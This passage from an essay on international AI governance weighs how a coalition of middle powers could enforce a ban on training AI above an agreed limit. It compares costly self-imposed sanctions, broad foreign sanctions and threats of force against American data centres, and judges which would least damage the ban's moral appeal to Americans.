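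Sanctions could strengthen that appeal if they cost the coalition something. A government that gave up profitable exports would show that it took the danger seriously. Penalties for a defined act, such as training a system above an agreed limit, would also clarify what the coalition objected to.

Foreign sanctions could also do a lot of damage. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Trump has said "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns about AI. Sanctions would make such claims easier to believe, because officials could present the ban as an attempt to take American technology or markets. Workers who lost their jobs would have reason to blame the coalition, even if they distrusted AI companies.

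Threats of force would do the most harm. The companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts military action as a last resort, but the alliance it describes includes the United States and China. A group of middle powers that threatened American data centres would frighten many of the Americans it hoped to persuade, and the discussion would turn to the threat.

Narrow sanctions would probably damage the ban's moral appeal least. The coalition could restrict its own data centres, pension funds and researchers first, so that it asked only for what it had already done. It could then withhold specialised equipment from any project, American or Chinese, that crossed a stated limit, without restricting hospitals and other ordinary users. If the Netherlands gave up sales of chipmaking machines to comply, Americans who already distrusted AI companies might take the ban seriously. They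 would have less reason to do so if member countries kept investing in the companies they condemned.
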